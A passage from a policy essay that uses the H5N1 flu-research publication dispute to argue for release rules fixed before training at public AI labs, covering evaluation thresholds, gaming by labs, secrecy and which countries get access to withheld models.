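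Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government then asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review the manuscripts. In December, the panel recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals held the papers back while they discussed it.

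Redaction was a reasonable compromise in principle, but health agencies and flu researchers in many countries had good reason to want the missing details, and no system existed for deciding who could have them. The World Health Organization (WHO) convened experts in Geneva in February 2012. They concluded that governments couldn't create such a system quickly enough and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay.

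The American panel reconsidered the revised manuscripts at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, with further clarifications. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The panel also judged that the details would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health agencies spot dangerous strains in nature. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome.

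The Dutch government, the second with a possible veto, then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad for publication. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

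The case is strongest as evidence that a late decision leaves few good options. By December, conference audiences and reviewers already knew the main result, the public money had been spent, and the only compromise depended on an access system that would have taken far longer to build than the journals could wait. The US government drew a similar conclusion. In March 2012, it told its agencies to look for such risks in the research they funded, and the following year it required a special review before funding some H5N1 experiments. The panel had better information in March, so its change of mind does not show that it was careless the first time. The absence of a known attack also does not show that publication was harmless.

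An AI lab can still withhold a model's weights after training, because nobody can reconstruct them from a conference talk. Fouchier did not have this advantage, since hearing that a few mutations make a virus spread through the air already tells people something useful. But the lab would face the same trouble as the panel if it wanted to share the model with only some people and had no approved users, secure facility or hosting budget ready.

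### Rules fixed before training

The alternative is to agree on the rules before the lab trains the model. At that stage, nobody knows whether the model will be dangerous, the team has no finished product to defend, and ministers have no launch date to keep. The table gives example rules for a biological threshold in a lab with seven member states.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model completes 50% of a private set of biology tasks after the evaluator's best attempt at harmful fine-tuning |
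| Evaluator | A government AI security institute, named before training, with full access to the weights for three months |
| Default if the result is unclear | The weights stay private for six months, and the evaluator then tests the model again |
| Appeal | The lab or any member state can ask a second institute to repeat the test, and five states can overturn the final result |
| Public reasons | The council publishes the result, the votes and its reasons within 15 days, but not the tasks |

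The default probably matters most, because many results will be unclear. If the rule doesn't specify one, the lab will follow its founding documents, which for a project like EUROPA require publication.

The funder also has to agree that a lab that withholds its model under the rule has still fulfilled its grant. Otherwise the lab loses money for being careful. This takes one sentence in the grant agreement and a list of what the lab must deliver instead, such as a technical report and a smaller model.

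CFG proposes something similar for a CERN for AI. Its Safety and Security Framework would set stricter standards for release and security as models passed thresholds fixed in advance. A separate Responsible Governance Plan would cover the institution itself, listing events that would trigger extra oversight or new bodies. CFG argues that a lab would otherwise have to make such changes under great pressure. It also suggests ARIA, a British research funding agency, as a precedent for early review. Programme leaders there spend three months defending their plans before independent experts, and get wide freedom only afterwards.

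EFAI could still adopt such rules, because its laboratory is not due to open until the second quarter of 2027. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the consortium, which is good for the researchers but leaves less time to negotiate the statutes. EUROPA is further along, so the Commission and Domyn would have to amend their agreement to include them.

### Rigidity, gaming and secrecy

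A threshold written in 2027 may be useless for a model that appears in 2029. The tests may have become too easy, or the main danger may be one that nobody had listed. A council could deal with this by making the procedure hard to change and the tests easier to change. The evaluator could replace outdated tasks or make them harder at any time before it sees the model's results. Making the threshold more lenient would require a supermajority vote, also held before the results are known. This protects against the most tempting abuse, which is to declare the threshold too strict just after a model has failed it. Repeated tightening could block harmless models, so the council should review the whole rule every year or two.

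A lab that knows the threshold can aim just below it. It could do this honestly by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and the rule would then have worked as intended. It could also make the model look safer by making only a weak attempt at harmful fine-tuning during testing, so the evaluator should do that fine-tuning.

A lab can also get a model to pass by testing it repeatedly. Suppose a model would complete 52% of all possible tasks, just above the 50% threshold. On a random set of 200 tasks, it has roughly a 26% chance of scoring below 50% and passing. If the lab can ask for three fresh tests and use the lowest score, that chance rises to about 60%. The rule should therefore combine the results of every test, including those done on appeal.

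Secrecy is harder to deal with because some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. The H5N1 panel heard classified information before its second vote, so outsiders could not fully judge its reasons. A council could let a few members of national parliaments with security clearances read what it can't publish. CFG recommends public safety assessments and protection for whistleblowers, and would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme. Whistleblowers would be especially useful because the lab's own staff may be the only people who know that it tested a model badly.

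### Who gets a model that the public can't have

When a lab withholds a model from the public, someone usually still has access to it. Under CFG's plan for distributing models, the institution would publish its early models openly. If a model were too risky to publish openly, the institution would license the weights to qualified companies in return for funding. For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and run the models for customers itself.

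The plan is simple, and it ties each step to danger instead of commercial convenience. But the second step gives companies the weights because they can pay, and any of them could leak the weights. CFG expects that revenue from the third step might exceed the cost of the research programmes. A lab that earns money from a model only if it calls the model dangerous has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and a lab with a publication deadline has a reason to understate it. Having an outside evaluator assess the model would help with both problems.

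CFG's proposal would also treat states unequally. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would get less sensitive research and cloud-based products. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be among the founders, and the lab could suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission. This is a reasonable way to protect a dangerous model, but withholding weights for the world's safety would then leave a few rich countries with a tool that the others lacked.

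The same complaint arose in the H5N1 dispute. Fouchier's virus was based on a sample from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing samples freely in 2007 because foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The WHO's members had agreed on a framework for sharing samples and benefits only months before the American panel asked for redaction. If the redaction had gone ahead, Indonesia might have needed a foreign government's approval to read research on its own virus.

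A public lab would have a similar problem if it trained a model on texts in Ukrainian, Swahili or Bengali and then kept it for its members. If the lab published the model instead, non-member countries where those languages are spoken would be exposed to any attack it made possible, without having had a vote on the decision. These countries might reasonably disagree about publication, since one with weak hospitals has more to fear from a pathogen and perhaps more to gain from a free medical assistant.

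An EDIC has to let other EU countries join on fair terms, but that helps only countries in the EU. For everyone else, the lab could promise before training that any health agency or university that meets the security conditions can apply to use a withheld model on the lab's servers, even if its country is not a member. It could also give non-members a non-voting seat when the council discusses a release. Members may refuse, because they would be giving up part of the advantage they paid for. If they do, they should at least apply the same security checks to their own ministries and companies as to foreign applicants, because a model that is too dangerous for a university in Nairobi may also be unsafe with a contractor in Paris.
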